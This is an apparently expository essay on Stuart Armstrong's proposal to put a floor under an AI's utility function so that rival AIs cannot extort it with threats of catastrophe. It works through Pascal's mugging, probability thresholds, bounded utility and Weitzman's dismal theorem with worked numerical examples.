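# Capping how much catastrophes count, to resist extortion: where the cutoff should sit

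## Why an agent that fears catastrophe can be extorted

Extortion is a demand backed by a threat to leave the victim worse off than if the extorter had done nothing. Anyone who cares about something can be extorted, and the worse the outcome an extorter can threaten, the more it can demand. A powerful AI that cared about humanity would care about catastrophes as large as human extinction, or larger, and a rival AI able to cause one could demand very large concessions for not doing so. In 2017 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a crude defence, which is to put a floor under the AI's scale of values so that every outcome worse than a chosen level counts as no worse than that level. Where the floor should sit, and whether human extinction belongs above or below it, depends on how threats work.

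The standard theory of rational choice assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is for the agent, with higher numbers being better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of a choice as the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A gamble with a 1% chance of −100 and a 99% chance of 0 therefore has an expected utility of −1, and an agent that follows the theory prefers it to a certain loss of 2. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so only the differences between utilities and the ratios of those differences are meaningful.

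Some outcomes add very large numbers to this average. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as any danger that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or permanently lose most of the worthwhile future open to it. Besides extinction, he includes three other classes, in which humanity stagnates for good, reaches technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it well and ruins it afterwards. On his account, all four are so bad because of the future that would be lost. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10^16 lives are still to come. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that it does not matter when a life takes place. It follows that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage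 point is worth at least a hundred million lives. He offers this as a reason to work on prevention, but an extorter can exploit the same calculation, because it implies that an agent with these values should be ready to give up a hundred million lives to remove a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of extinction.

Some outcomes are worse than extinction, since a future could hold so much suffering that an empty universe would be better. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The AI design essay *hyperexistential separation* uses "hyperexistential risk" for any AI whose effects would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The essay also explains why such outcomes matter for extortion. If an AI contains an exact description of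 what humans value and is not immune to threats, that description also identifies the worst possible state of the world, which is the most effective thing to threaten the AI with.

### The extortion game

In 2016 Armstrong modeled extortion as a short game. The extorter moves first. It can leave things alone, which leads to the default point (what would happen if nobody made a threat or an offer), or it can issue a threat. After a threat, the victim either surrenders, which ends the game, or resists. If the victim resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or drops it.

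*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives a numerical example of the game. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each and value money in proportion to its amount. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice (extorter) | Bob (victim) |
|---|---|---|
| Default: Alice makes no threat | 10,000 | 10,000 |
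| Bob surrenders | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Bob resists, Alice drops the threat | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bob resists, Alice presses the button | 9,500 | 0 |

Armstrong's conditions concern the order of these payoffs. Surrender has to be the best outcome for the extorter, or the threat has no point. Carrying out the threat has to leave the extorter worse off than dropping it, and worse off than the default. The victim has to find surrender worse than the default. These conditions are not enough to make a threat extortion, because ordinary commerce also involves threats, as when each side in a trade negotiation hints that it will walk away. But a customer who refuses a price is no worse off than if he had never entered the shop. In extortion, an executed threat, one that the extorter carries out because the victim refused, leaves the victim worse off than the default. Bob would have 0 instead of 10,000,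 and he would much prefer that Alice had no button. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* adds a condition that Armstrong leaves implicit, that the victim must prefer paying to being punished, since otherwise he has no reason to pay.

The table gives no reason for Alice to press the button. Once Bob has refused, pressing costs her $500 and gains her nothing. If both reason backwards from the last move, Bob expects her to drop the threat, so he would refuse, so she never makes it. Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, treats this as the threatener's main difficulty. His game has nearly the same moves (the victim resists or complies, the threatener accepts or punishes), and he observes that carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener or is irrational, which makes threats implausible. To make a threat more believable,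 the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational, as Ellsberg thinks Hitler did by actually being irrational.

Better information about each other does not determine whether the extorter or the victim wins. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The extorter might foresee a refusal and give up. It is just as plausible that the extorter first commits to punishing a refusal, in a way the victim can verify, and that the victim foresees the punishment and gives in.

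### Why the default point is hard to fix

Whether something counts as extortion or trade depends on the default point, and parties to a dispute seldom agree on what the default is. Armstrong's first case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, and that the Soviets were recklessly violating it. For the Soviets, the default was that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default looked like nuclear war, and almost nothing counts as extortion relative to that default.

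Duck of Minerva's *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship* (2022) recounts that the crisis ended when the Soviets halted their deployment in return for American promises not to invade Cuba and to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey and Italy. Robert Kennedy promised the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would be removed, on condition that nobody announced it. Judged from the Soviet default, this was a fair exchange of missiles for missiles, but judged from the American default, it was a payment to a government for undoing something it should never have begun. If Washington had held firmly to its own default and to a rule of never paying extorters, it would have had to refuse the deal.

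Armstrong's pay dispute has the same structure with lower stakes. Management wants to cut wages. The union replies that the company has long paid decently, so a cut departs from the default. Management replies that the default is a profitable company, and that in a declining industry profitability means declining pay. If each side treats the other's position as extortion and refuses on principle, the result is a strike that both may regret. If they bargain and reach the outline of an understanding, it becomes unclear whether that outline is the default for the next round. Negotiators know this and try to change what counts as the default. For example, an envoy who says that his president is crazy and needs some sort of concession presents the danger as already there and asks for help with it.

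Defining the default more carefully helps a little. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests, as one possible definition, what an agent would have done if it were only maximizing its own utility. This works for Alice, who has no selfish reason to spend $500 on ruining Bob. But if she enjoyed ruining people, pressing the button would become the default, and her demand for $1,000 would count as an offer to forgo a pleasure. Extorters would then have a motive to acquire such tastes, or to fake them. Another definition asks what the other party would do if it thought that no threat or offer could move its target. That handles many cases better, since an extorter who expects no payment usually won't make the threat, but somebody still has to work out the answer honestly, and both parties have an interest in getting it wrong.

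Another question is whether the default should describe what normally happens or what ought to happen. In Robert Nozick's example, a slave's owner beats him regularly and proposes to skip a beating in return for some service. The proposal is an offer when compared with the normal course of events, but a threat when compared with the morally expected course, in which nobody beats the man.

Formal bargaining theory has not escaped the difficulty. It works out a deal from a "disagreement point", what each side gets if talks fail, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of compromise between agents that never actually bargain, discusses two ways to choose it. One is the equilibrium that the players would reach without any deal. The other is the "threat point" of John Nash's 1953 theory, where the players pick their fallback actions in order to strengthen their bargaining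 position. The choice can matter a great deal. Nash's solution selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Apply it to Alice and Bob, with money they can hand over freely. If the disagreement point is the default, they have nothing to bargain about and each keeps $10,000. If it is the pressed button, at 9,500 and 0, the solution splits the remaining $10,500 evenly, and Alice ends with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250. (The sum is an illustration and not from the study, which does note that threat points can lead to outcomes worse than an equilibrium without a deal.)

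So even with a rule such as "never give in to extortion", most of the difficulty lies in choosing the default. If the default is too favourable to the agent, the rule rejects ordinary bargains, and if it is too low, the agent mistakes extortion for trade. Armstrong thinks that picking some default matters more than picking the right one, because people can adjust once they know it. This is plausible inside a company or a legal system, but it helps less between parties who meet once and share no norms.

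### How much the victim will concede

An agent that maximizes expected utility and has no special rule about threats just compares two numbers. Let c be the cost of giving in, D the harm that the executed threat would do, both measured from the default, and q the probability that the extorter carries out the threat after a refusal. Surrender costs c for certain. Refusal costs D with probability q and nothing otherwise, which is an expected cost of q × D. The agent gives in when

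c < q × D.

The right-hand side is the concession limit, the most the agent will give up to avoid the threat. Bob stands to lose $10,000, so a demand for $1,000 succeeds if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will press the button. A demand for $10 succeeds above 0.1%, and a demand for $9,000 only above 90%. Ellsberg's threatener had to make the threat "sufficiently plausible", which here means that q must exceed c divided by D. For the same demand, a threat of ten times the harm needs only a tenth of the probability, so if D is large enough, even a very implausible threat can succeed.

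The cost c can be much larger than the sum demanded, because giving in encourages others to try. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests this may be why so many people feel strongly that one should not pay. Onlookers can also change the extorter's side of the calculation, as *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* discusses. Large threats can also be expensive to carry out. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000 instead of $500, she would be risking five times what she hoped to gain, and *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* concludes that extorters would not necessarily choose arbitrarily big threats. This restrains extorters unevenly, because what a threat costs the extorter need not grow in step with how much the victim dreads it. An extorter who is confident that the victim will give in hardly has to consider that cost.

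A made-up scale shows what the formula does to an agent that fears catastrophe. Give the present world, with its ordinary prospects, a utility of 0. Give human extinction −100, and give the worst outcome that a hostile agent could deliberately arrange −10,000. These values come from no source, and nobody knows the true ratio between them; they serve only to make the arithmetic visible. Now let an extorter make a threat that it is 1% likely to carry out. If it threatens extinction, the agent will concede at most 0.01 × 100 = 1, a hundredth of the loss in extinction. If it threatens the worst outcome, the agent will concede up to

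0.01 × 10,000 = 100,

a loss as bad as extinction itself. An agent built to protect humanity would, just short of that limit, allow almost the whole loss that extinction would bring, so as to escape a threat that has a 99% chance of coming to nothing. At 2% the limit is 200, and the extorter could demand the extinction of humanity outright and get it.

The result depends on the made-up ratio. With the worst outcome at −1,000, a 1% threat would extract no more than 10. But if the scale has no bottom, no ratio protects the agent, and there is no limit to what it can be made to concede. For any demand c and any fixed probability q above zero, the extorter only has to threaten a harm greater than c divided by q. On the scale above, a demand of 1,000 (ten times the loss in extinction) requires a threatened harm of more than 100,000 if q is 1%, and more than a billion if q is one in a million.

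The product of q and D stays bounded only if q eventually falls at least in proportion as D rises, so that ten times the harm comes with at most a tenth of the probability. Wilder threats are harder to believe, but nothing guarantees that q falls this fast, least of all against an extorter that can demonstrate what it is able to do. Unbounded value also causes trouble for expected utility outside extortion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its article on rivals to the theory, lists unbounded value among four major challenges. An agent that wants a bound on what it can lose to threats, and still wants to compare expected utilities, has to impose the bound itself, either by disregarding small enough probabilities or by not counting harm beyond some level.

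## 2007 to 2015: earlier cutoffs, by probability and by severity

AI researchers and philosophers took up the idea of disregarding small probabilities because of a thought experiment about a mugger. Climate economists limited how much harm counts because some of their calculations otherwise had no finite answer.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with that many threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite bliss in heaven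 outweighs any earthly cost. One reply to the wager is that there are many other possible gods, whose infinite rewards and punishments would cancel out. The mugging uses finite numbers, which would have to cancel exactly, and nothing ensures that they do.

The threat is absurd, but multiplying its probability by the number of victims still supports giving in to the mugger. On a common formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A universe with such a mugger in it takes a long description, so q is tiny. But the number of victims takes only a few characters to write down, so the mugger can raise it enormously while barely lowering q. Yudkowsky's example is to multiply 3^^^^3 by a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long and then a 1. The result is still, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3. A person would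 dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that does the multiplication, since nothing in its program need make it treat the result as a sign of error. He said he had no solution.

Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer in *Pascal's mugging*. His mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he proposes that Pascal hand over his wallet now and collect a multiple of its contents tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in a thousand that the man would repay 100 livres, but a much smaller chance that he would repay 20,000, since he probably doesn't own that much. Because q falls as the promise grows, Pascal is safe. Then the mugger claims magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain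 is 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Someone with unlimited power could keep any promise, so promising more no longer makes the mugger less credible.

The mugger's argument doesn't depend on magic either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a man in a pub asks for a pint, and the case for buying it rests on realistic, though minute, chances that everyday actions affect the whole future of humanity.

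### Rules for ignoring small probabilities

One way out is to make q fall as fast as D rises. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* discusses a suggestion of this kind by the economist Robin Hanson. If a mugger could really harm 20 quadrillion people, very few people could be in a position to decide the fate of so many others, so the chance that you are one of them is perhaps 1 in 20 quadrillion. This penalty cancels the size of the threat, but it also applies to real problems. Billions or trillions of people may live through the coming centuries, so by this reasoning we should start by putting humanity's chance of doing anything about global warming at one in hundreds of billions or less, which seems far too pessimistic.

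A simpler rule sets a threshold ε and treats any outcome less probable than ε as impossible. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace it to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. As it stands, the rule is easy to exploit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of a friend who ignores all probabilities of 1/20 or less. You offer to roll a twenty-sided die. On 1 to 19 you pay him a penny, and on 20 he pays you everything he has. He sees no way to lose, so he keeps playing and is soon ruined, and the same bet works against a smaller ε if the die has more sides.

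What the rule ignores also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. A probability of 1/2 of ten years of happy life is well above any sensible threshold ε, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below ε, and an agent that lists them separately would ignore them all. Ignoring improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes does not help much. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, versions of that rule lead to circular preferences or to choosing an option plainly worse than another.

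ε has to be very small. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks, and few of us think this irrational.

Armstrong tried a more careful version two years before he proposed the floor. The agent of Armstrong (2015), in *Anti-Pascaline agent*, does not discard single outcomes. It considers whole policies, where a policy M fixes every decision it will make in any circumstances, and for each one it works out how probable the various levels of utility u are. It then finds two cut points, max(M), the lowest number for which

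P(u ≥ max(M), given M) ≤ ε,

and min(M), the highest number for which

P(u ≤ min(M), given M) ≤ ε.

The agent counts utilities above the upper point as max(M) and utilities below the lower point as min(M). It then averages the results and picks the policy with the highest average. With ε at one in a million, Pascal would keep his wallet, because the 1,000 quadrillion happy days lie far above the upper point.

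Since the threshold ε applies to a whole policy, small risks can add up. Armstrong illustrates this with coupons that cost next to nothing and pay 1 unit of utility with some probability. An agent that knows it will see only one coupon, with a probability of 0.75ε, doesn't buy it. If it knows it will see two, it buys both, because together they give it a chance of about 1.5ε of winning something. A short-sighted agent that applies ε to each purchase separately would refuse both. It would, however, buy a coupon with a probability of 1.5ε whenever it was offered one. If there is only a 50% chance of such an offer, the far-sighted agent sees a total chance of 0.75ε and decides in advance not to buy.

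A reader gave Armstrong the example of a self-driving car that ignores risks below one in ten thousand. The car would repeatedly overtake into oncoming traffic, and after about ten thousand attempts it would have a horrific accident. Applying the threshold to the car's whole working life solves this problem, because the car would then take the accumulated risk into account.

Another commenter objected to the idea itself. Suppose the agent can give up 1 unit of utility for an ε/2 chance at an outcome with a utility of 4/ε. That chance has an expected utility of 2, but the anti-Pascaline agent turns it down. The commenter argued that turning it down means holding that the outcome is not worth 4/ε, so the utility function was wrong and one should correct it instead of changing the decision rule. Armstrong replied that people's values are fairly solid for everyday events and very tentative for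 extreme ones. He granted that one could bound utility directly, but thought that any such bound would be arbitrary, whereas in his own design the probabilities determine where the bound falls.

### What a credible extorter does to the threshold

That feature is a weakness against a serious extorter, whose threat is not improbable. Armstrong wrote that the heart of the problem was the combination of high utility and low probability, which is right for muggers with magic powers. He mentioned exploitation only in passing, as the damage from being known to be open to a mugging.

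If ε is one in a million, the earlier 1% threat of the worst outcome, at −10,000 on the made-up scale, has a probability ten thousand times ε, so the agent does not trim that outcome from the distribution. The concession limit stays at 100, as it was without a threshold. If the extorter threatens something a hundred times worse, at −1,000,000, the limit rises to 10,000. In effect the extorter chooses where min(M) lies, because the lower bound drops to any outcome it threatens with q above ε. Ellsberg's ways of making a threat believable can raise q that far.

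There is one exception, which arises because the agent chooses its policy in advance. Suppose the agent thinks it has only a one in 100,000 chance of ever meeting such an extorter. If its policy is to refuse, the total probability of an executed threat is then one in ten million. This is below ε, so the agent will plan to refuse and will keep to that plan even when it faces a credible extorter. If the chance of meeting one is instead one in 1,000, the total probability is one in 100,000, which is above ε, so the harm counts in full. The cutoff therefore protects the agent only when extortion is so rare that the agent hardly needs a policy for it.

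### Small changes in the risk of extinction

A probability threshold has also looked dangerous because it seems to rule out most work against extinction. The risk reduction in Bostrom's estimate was only one in a hundred million, so an agent that ignored any chance below one in a million of making a difference would give it no value. That agent would still pay extorters whose threats were credible, while neglecting the dangers it was meant to prevent.

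Whether this happens depends on what the agent applies its threshold to. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) compares extinction with an election. A voter's candidate already has some middling chance of winning, and the vote raises it slightly. Likewise, humanity has a substantial probability of going extinct early and a substantial probability of surviving, and any one project shifts a little probability from the first outcome to the second. The probability of survival is substantial with or without the project, and only the difference between the two is small.

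If extinction has a probability of 10%, it lies nowhere near the worst millionth of the distribution, so the anti-Pascaline agent counts a reduction of one in a hundred million at full value. Beckstead and Thomas call this type of rule tail discounting, and in their version extreme outcomes only break ties. Kosonen (2023) similarly argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that discounting small probabilities does not undermine the case for caring mainly about the far future. The objection that a threshold makes an agent neglect extinction therefore holds against the crude rule but largely fails against the refined one. It would still hold against the refined rule for a cause of extinction so unlikely that the total risk fell below ε.

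Tarsney proves that a rule that also ignores small differences in probability leads to cyclic preferences. In a version of his proof with round numbers, there are 1,000 equally likely states of the world, and you begin with 1,001 extra years of happy life in all of them. At each step you may add one year in every state if you give up 1,001 years in one state, a different one each time. An agent that never gives up a sure gain of a year to avoid a one-in-a-thousand shift in probability accepts every step. After 1,000 steps it has gained 1,000 years in every state and lost 1,001, so it is certain to have 1,000 extra years, one fewer than it started with.

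Unless there is a best or a worst possible outcome, any rule that avoids such circular preferences and always prefers a better certain outcome to a worse one must therefore sometimes give great weight to small shifts in probability between good and bad outcomes. This is welcome for protecting humanity, but it does nothing against extortion. Tail discounting also has its own defect. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* notes that a trader can offer an agent that discounts tails a series of exchanges that leaves it worse off for certain.

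A more recent proposal of this kind, *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026), treats openness to Pascal-type offers as a class of vulnerability in autonomous systems. It recommends a context-dependent threshold for "rationally negligible" probabilities, well-calibrated probabilities, and a bound on utility. Of these, only the bound on utility limits what a credible extorter can get.

### The price of a bound on utility

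With a bound on utility, the agent limits D instead of q. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives an example in which the agent counts no reward above 20 billion and the mugger asks for $20. The mugger has to convince the agent that his chance of delivering is more than one in a billion, and a larger promise won't help him. According to the same source, there is no good way to choose the bound. If it is too high, the mugging works, and if it is too low, the agent reaches it and has no reason to do anything further.

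Beckstead and Thomas show that every alternative also has a drawback. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives you 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks like an improvement, because it multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 exchanges, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

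If all the tickets can be compared, there are three ways to respond to the conclusion that the last is better than the first. You can be *reckless* and accept it, along with the view that any chance of a prize, however small, is better than any given sure good if the prize is large enough. You can be *timid* and hold that at some point a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. Or you can give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

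The same trilemma holds for harms, where it is the general form of the extortion problem. An agent that is reckless about harms will accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently many more, so its concessions have no limit. Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent that maximizes expected value is timid about harms exactly when there is a lower bound on how bad things can be. For some amounts of suffering, an agent with such a bound will choose a 49.9% chance of almost unlimited suffering over a 50% chance of far less.

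They find this hard to accept. They are especially sceptical of a lower bound, because further years of a bad life do not seem to get less bad as they accumulate. Any bound also makes the agent's choices depend on things it cannot affect. If what matters is the total value of the universe, an agent close to its bound has little reason to help anyone, and how close it is may depend on what happened in remote galaxies long ago. In their example, we could hardly call it trivial to greatly improve hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty because many good things had already happened elsewhere. An agent near a lower bound would likewise have little reason to help, because so many bad things had already happened.

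A bounded utility can either flatten out gradually, so that a worse outcome always counts as at least slightly worse, or stop changing at some level, as with the floor Armstrong proposed in 2017. Tarsney considers the second kind. In his example, any outcome at least as bad as a trillion people living long, miserable lives gets the lowest possible utility. He calls this property "desensitizing" and does not find it at all plausible. His objection and those of Beckstead and Thomas concern how bad outcomes really are, not whether an agent surrounded by extorters might do better to act as if the scale stopped somewhere, even though it doesn't.

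### The dismal theorem

In climate economics, one could calculate the consequences of choosing a bound. Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much a society should give up now to protect its future consumption, roughly what people have to live on, when nobody knows how strongly the climate will respond to greenhouse gases. Economists usually assume that a loss hurts more the less one has, and the functions they commonly use have utility falling without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman combined this with a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of losses shrinks only slowly as they become more extreme. The tail was fat because the limited record leaves uncertain how variable the climate's response is, and averaging over the possibilities puts considerable probability on extreme outcomes.

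On these assumptions the expected loss is infinite. To get a finite number, Weitzman had to impose a lower bound on consumption, which he tied to the value society places on the survival of civilization. His "dismal theorem" is that as this bound is relaxed, the amount of present consumption worth giving up for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Set today's consumption at 1 and let the utility of consumption c be −1/(2c²), which is one of the standard functions. Utility is then −0.5 today, −50 at a tenth of today's consumption and −5,000 at a hundredth. Suppose that consumption stays at 1 with a probability of 99%, and that the other 1% is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, a constant density of 0.1. Now impose a bound b and count any consumption below b as if it were b. The bad 1% lowers expected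 utility by

0.1 × ∫ dc/(2c²) from b to 0.1, plus 0.1 × b × 1/(2b²), which comes to 0.1 × (1/b − 5).

| Lower bound b | Chance of ending up below it | Expected loss from the bad 1% | Share of consumption worth paying to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 78% |
| 0.001 | 0.01% | 99.5 | 93% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001% | 999.5 | 98% |

Once b is small, lowering it tenfold raises the expected loss about tenfold, even though the risk itself is the same in every row. In the last three rows, a little over half of the expected loss comes from outcomes below the bound, whose probability is at most one in a thousand and on which nobody has data. Yet the choice of bound determines whether the society should spend less than a third of everything it has on prevention or nearly all of it.

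The result also depends on how steeply utility falls. With a utility of −1/c, each tenfold cut in the bound adds only about 0.23 to the expected loss, but the loss still grows without limit as the bound approaches zero. With logarithmic utility, the loss levels off at about 0.033, so the bound hardly matters. Weitzman's own distribution puts more probability close to zero than an even spread does, so his theorem holds even with a less steep utility function than the one in the table.

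William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and utility falls without limit near zero consumption. He especially doubted the second condition, because it implies that a society should pay almost any price to remove a tiny chance of a killer asteroid, and no society behaves that way. Robert Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also rejected the idea that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. He found that if that value is limited, fat tails don't necessarily lead to an extreme answer, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. He added that a society also faces other possible catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism, and cannot spend most of its income on each one.

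Nordhaus and Pindyck give good reasons to reject an infinite answer and accept some bound, but those reasons don't determine where the bound should lie. Weitzman had anticipated the use of a bound and pointed out that the result would be very sensitive to its location. The table shows how much is still undecided once some bound is accepted.

The choice of bound matters more under extortion. In the climate example, the bad 1% is spread over the whole range from 0 to 0.1, and only a small part of it falls near the bound. An extorter with a 1% threat can put all of that probability on the worst outcome that still counts. With the utility function from the table and a bound of 0.01, the concession limit is 1% of roughly 5,000, or 50. With a bound of 0.001, it is 1% of roughly 500,000, or 5,000, so lowering the bound tenfold lets the extorter demand a hundred times as much. Even with logarithmic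 utility, where the bound made almost no difference to the climate risk, lowering it always raises the limit.

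## 2017: a floor under an AI's utility

Armstrong proposed the floor in *Change utility, reduce extortion*, a 2017 forum post. He supposes that the designers of a friendly AI, one that pursues what is good for humanity, have worked out that it should maximize an unbounded utility function U. Another AI can then threaten the friendly AI with any amount of harm. Armstrong called the floor a crude hack. In a note he added later, he explained that he intended it only to make extremely terrible outcomes less likely and the AI slightly less vulnerable, not to solve extortion. He told a commenter that he was trying to escape the extortion version of Pascal's mugging.

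### Cutting U off at z

The designers first pick a level z that U would never fall below "naturally and realistically". By "naturally" Armstrong means that incompetence or indifference could not push U that low, so some AI would have to lower it deliberately. By "realistically" he means that the designers are confident that U is extremely unlikely to get below z by chance, or because somebody has built an AI that minimizes U. They then replace U with

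U′ = max(U, z).

Outcomes above z keep their utility, and all outcomes below it count as z. Almost nothing except a hostile AI could cause an outcome below z, so the agent's false view of such outcomes should rarely affect its actions. A commenter objected that the designers would have to be very confident in their estimate of z. Armstrong answered that they can weigh the likely losses and gains, as with any other decision.

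Take the made-up scale from before, with the present world at 0, extinction at −100 and the worst outcome a hostile agent could arrange at −10,000, and let z be −200. Extinction is then above the floor and still counts in full, as Armstrong intended, so the agent does not ignore an approaching asteroid (one commenter had feared it would). A 1% threat of the worst outcome now counts as a 1% threat of −200, and the concession limit falls from 100 to

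0.01 × 200 = 2.

| Probability that the extorter carries out the threat | Concession limit without a floor | Concession limit with a floor at −200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 |

With the floor, a threat has to be 50% likely, instead of 1%, before it can take as much from the agent as extinction would. The floor limits D but not q, so an extorter that has irrevocably committed to its threat can still get nearly 200, twice the loss in extinction.

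A lower limit also makes some extortion unprofitable. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists, as one condition for successful extortion, that the threat hurts the victim much more than the extorter. The floor limits that harm as the victim measures it. An extorter that loses the equivalent of 5 units making its threat believable would gain overall if it could extract 100, but not if it could extract only 2.

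The floor should also make executed threats less terrible, which was Armstrong's main purpose. He argued that no extorter would threaten to reduce U below z, because the agent would not regard that as a threat. This is a little too strong, because under U′ a threat of −10,000 works just as well as a threat of −200. An extorter will stop at −200 if greater harm is harder to arrange. But if the threat it can most easily carry out is one of −10,000, the floor gives it no reason to look for a milder one.

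A practical advantage of the floor over a rule against giving in to extorters is that the agent doesn't need to recognize extortion. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider an AI that gives itself a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail, and they face the familiar problem of telling blackmail from ordinary bargaining. An agent with U′ doesn't have to tell them apart or set a default point, because ordinary bargains take place above z, where U′ and U agree.

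### Keeping the order below the floor

Below z, U′ is flat. If the world is at −10,000 and the agent could raise it to −300 but no further, U′ gives it no reason to bother. For anyone unhappy about this, Armstrong offered a second function, U″. With U″ the agent still ranks the very bad outcomes in their correct order, but an extorter does best by threatening an outcome at exactly z − 1. He drew the function as a graph without a formula. The following formula is a reconstruction that has both properties, and his own curve may differ in its details:

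U″ = U, if U ≥ z − 1

U″ = z − 1/2 + 1/(2(z − U)), if U < z − 1.

U″ follows U down to z − 1, jumps back up almost to z just below that point, and then sinks slowly towards z − 1/2 without ever reaching it. With z at −200 it gives these values:

| U | U′ | U″ |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −100 | −100 |
| −200 | −200 | −200 |
| −201 | −200 | −201 |
| −202 | −200 | −200.25 |
| −300 | −200 | −200.495 |
| −10,000 | −200 | −200.49995 |

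At a probability of 1%, a threat of −201 has a concession limit of 2.01, while any worse threat has a limit below 2.005. The extorter therefore has a very small incentive to choose the milder threat, even when the worse one would require no extra resources. A deeper dip, say to z − 50, would strengthen this incentive but raise the concession limit to 2.5.

The agent ranks the outcomes below −201 correctly but gives almost no weight to the differences between them. It would give up at most about 0.005 units to raise the world from −10,000 to −300, an improvement of 9,700 units according to U.

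Any curve with Armstrong's two properties also has a more serious flaw. The outcome at z − 1 has to be the lowest point on the curve, or extorters would not aim for it. The agent therefore prefers every outcome below z − 1 to that one, including the worst possible outcome. Armstrong granted that the utility is weird around z, but replied that the AI would not want to be there and would almost certainly not get there by accident. That may be right about accidents, but an extorter would aim for exactly this value. If an extorter carried out its threat, the world would be at −201, and the agent would gain by making it slightly worse. It would even choose −10,000 if that were the only alternative.

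A simpler curve avoids this by having the utility sink gradually from z towards z − 1 as U falls from z without limit. The agent then always prefers a better outcome to a worse one. Extorters get a slightly higher limit for worse threats, between 2 and 2.01, but this is a minor drawback compared with an agent that wants to make a disaster worse.

### Threats aimed at gains

All these limits assume that the agent starts at 0. For an agent whose default has a utility of u, the limit for a threat that reaches the floor is

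q × (u − z),

and the floor only fixes z. An extorter can therefore look for leverage at the other end of the scale.

In the comments on *Change utility, reduce extortion*, a reader pointed out that U has no upper limit either, so the extorter could threaten to keep U from rising above some value: "An infinite stick is persuasive, but so is an infinite carrot." How serious this problem is depends on where the gains would come from. If the agent could never get them on its own, the extorter is making an offer, as Bostrom's mugger does when he promises extra happy days. A 1% chance that a hostile AI will deliver a gain of 10,000 is worth a concession of 100, the same amount the floor was supposed to save. No floor can prevent this, because nothing in the bargain falls below the default.

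Blocking gains the agent would have achieved anyway is extortion, but the loss may be modest. The present world's 0 on the made-up scale already includes its ordinary prospects. An extorter that permanently froze humanity at its present level would remove those prospects, but the result would presumably still be no worse than extinction, so the harm is at most 100 and the limit at most 1. The threat becomes unlimited only if the agent's expected gains are unlimited.

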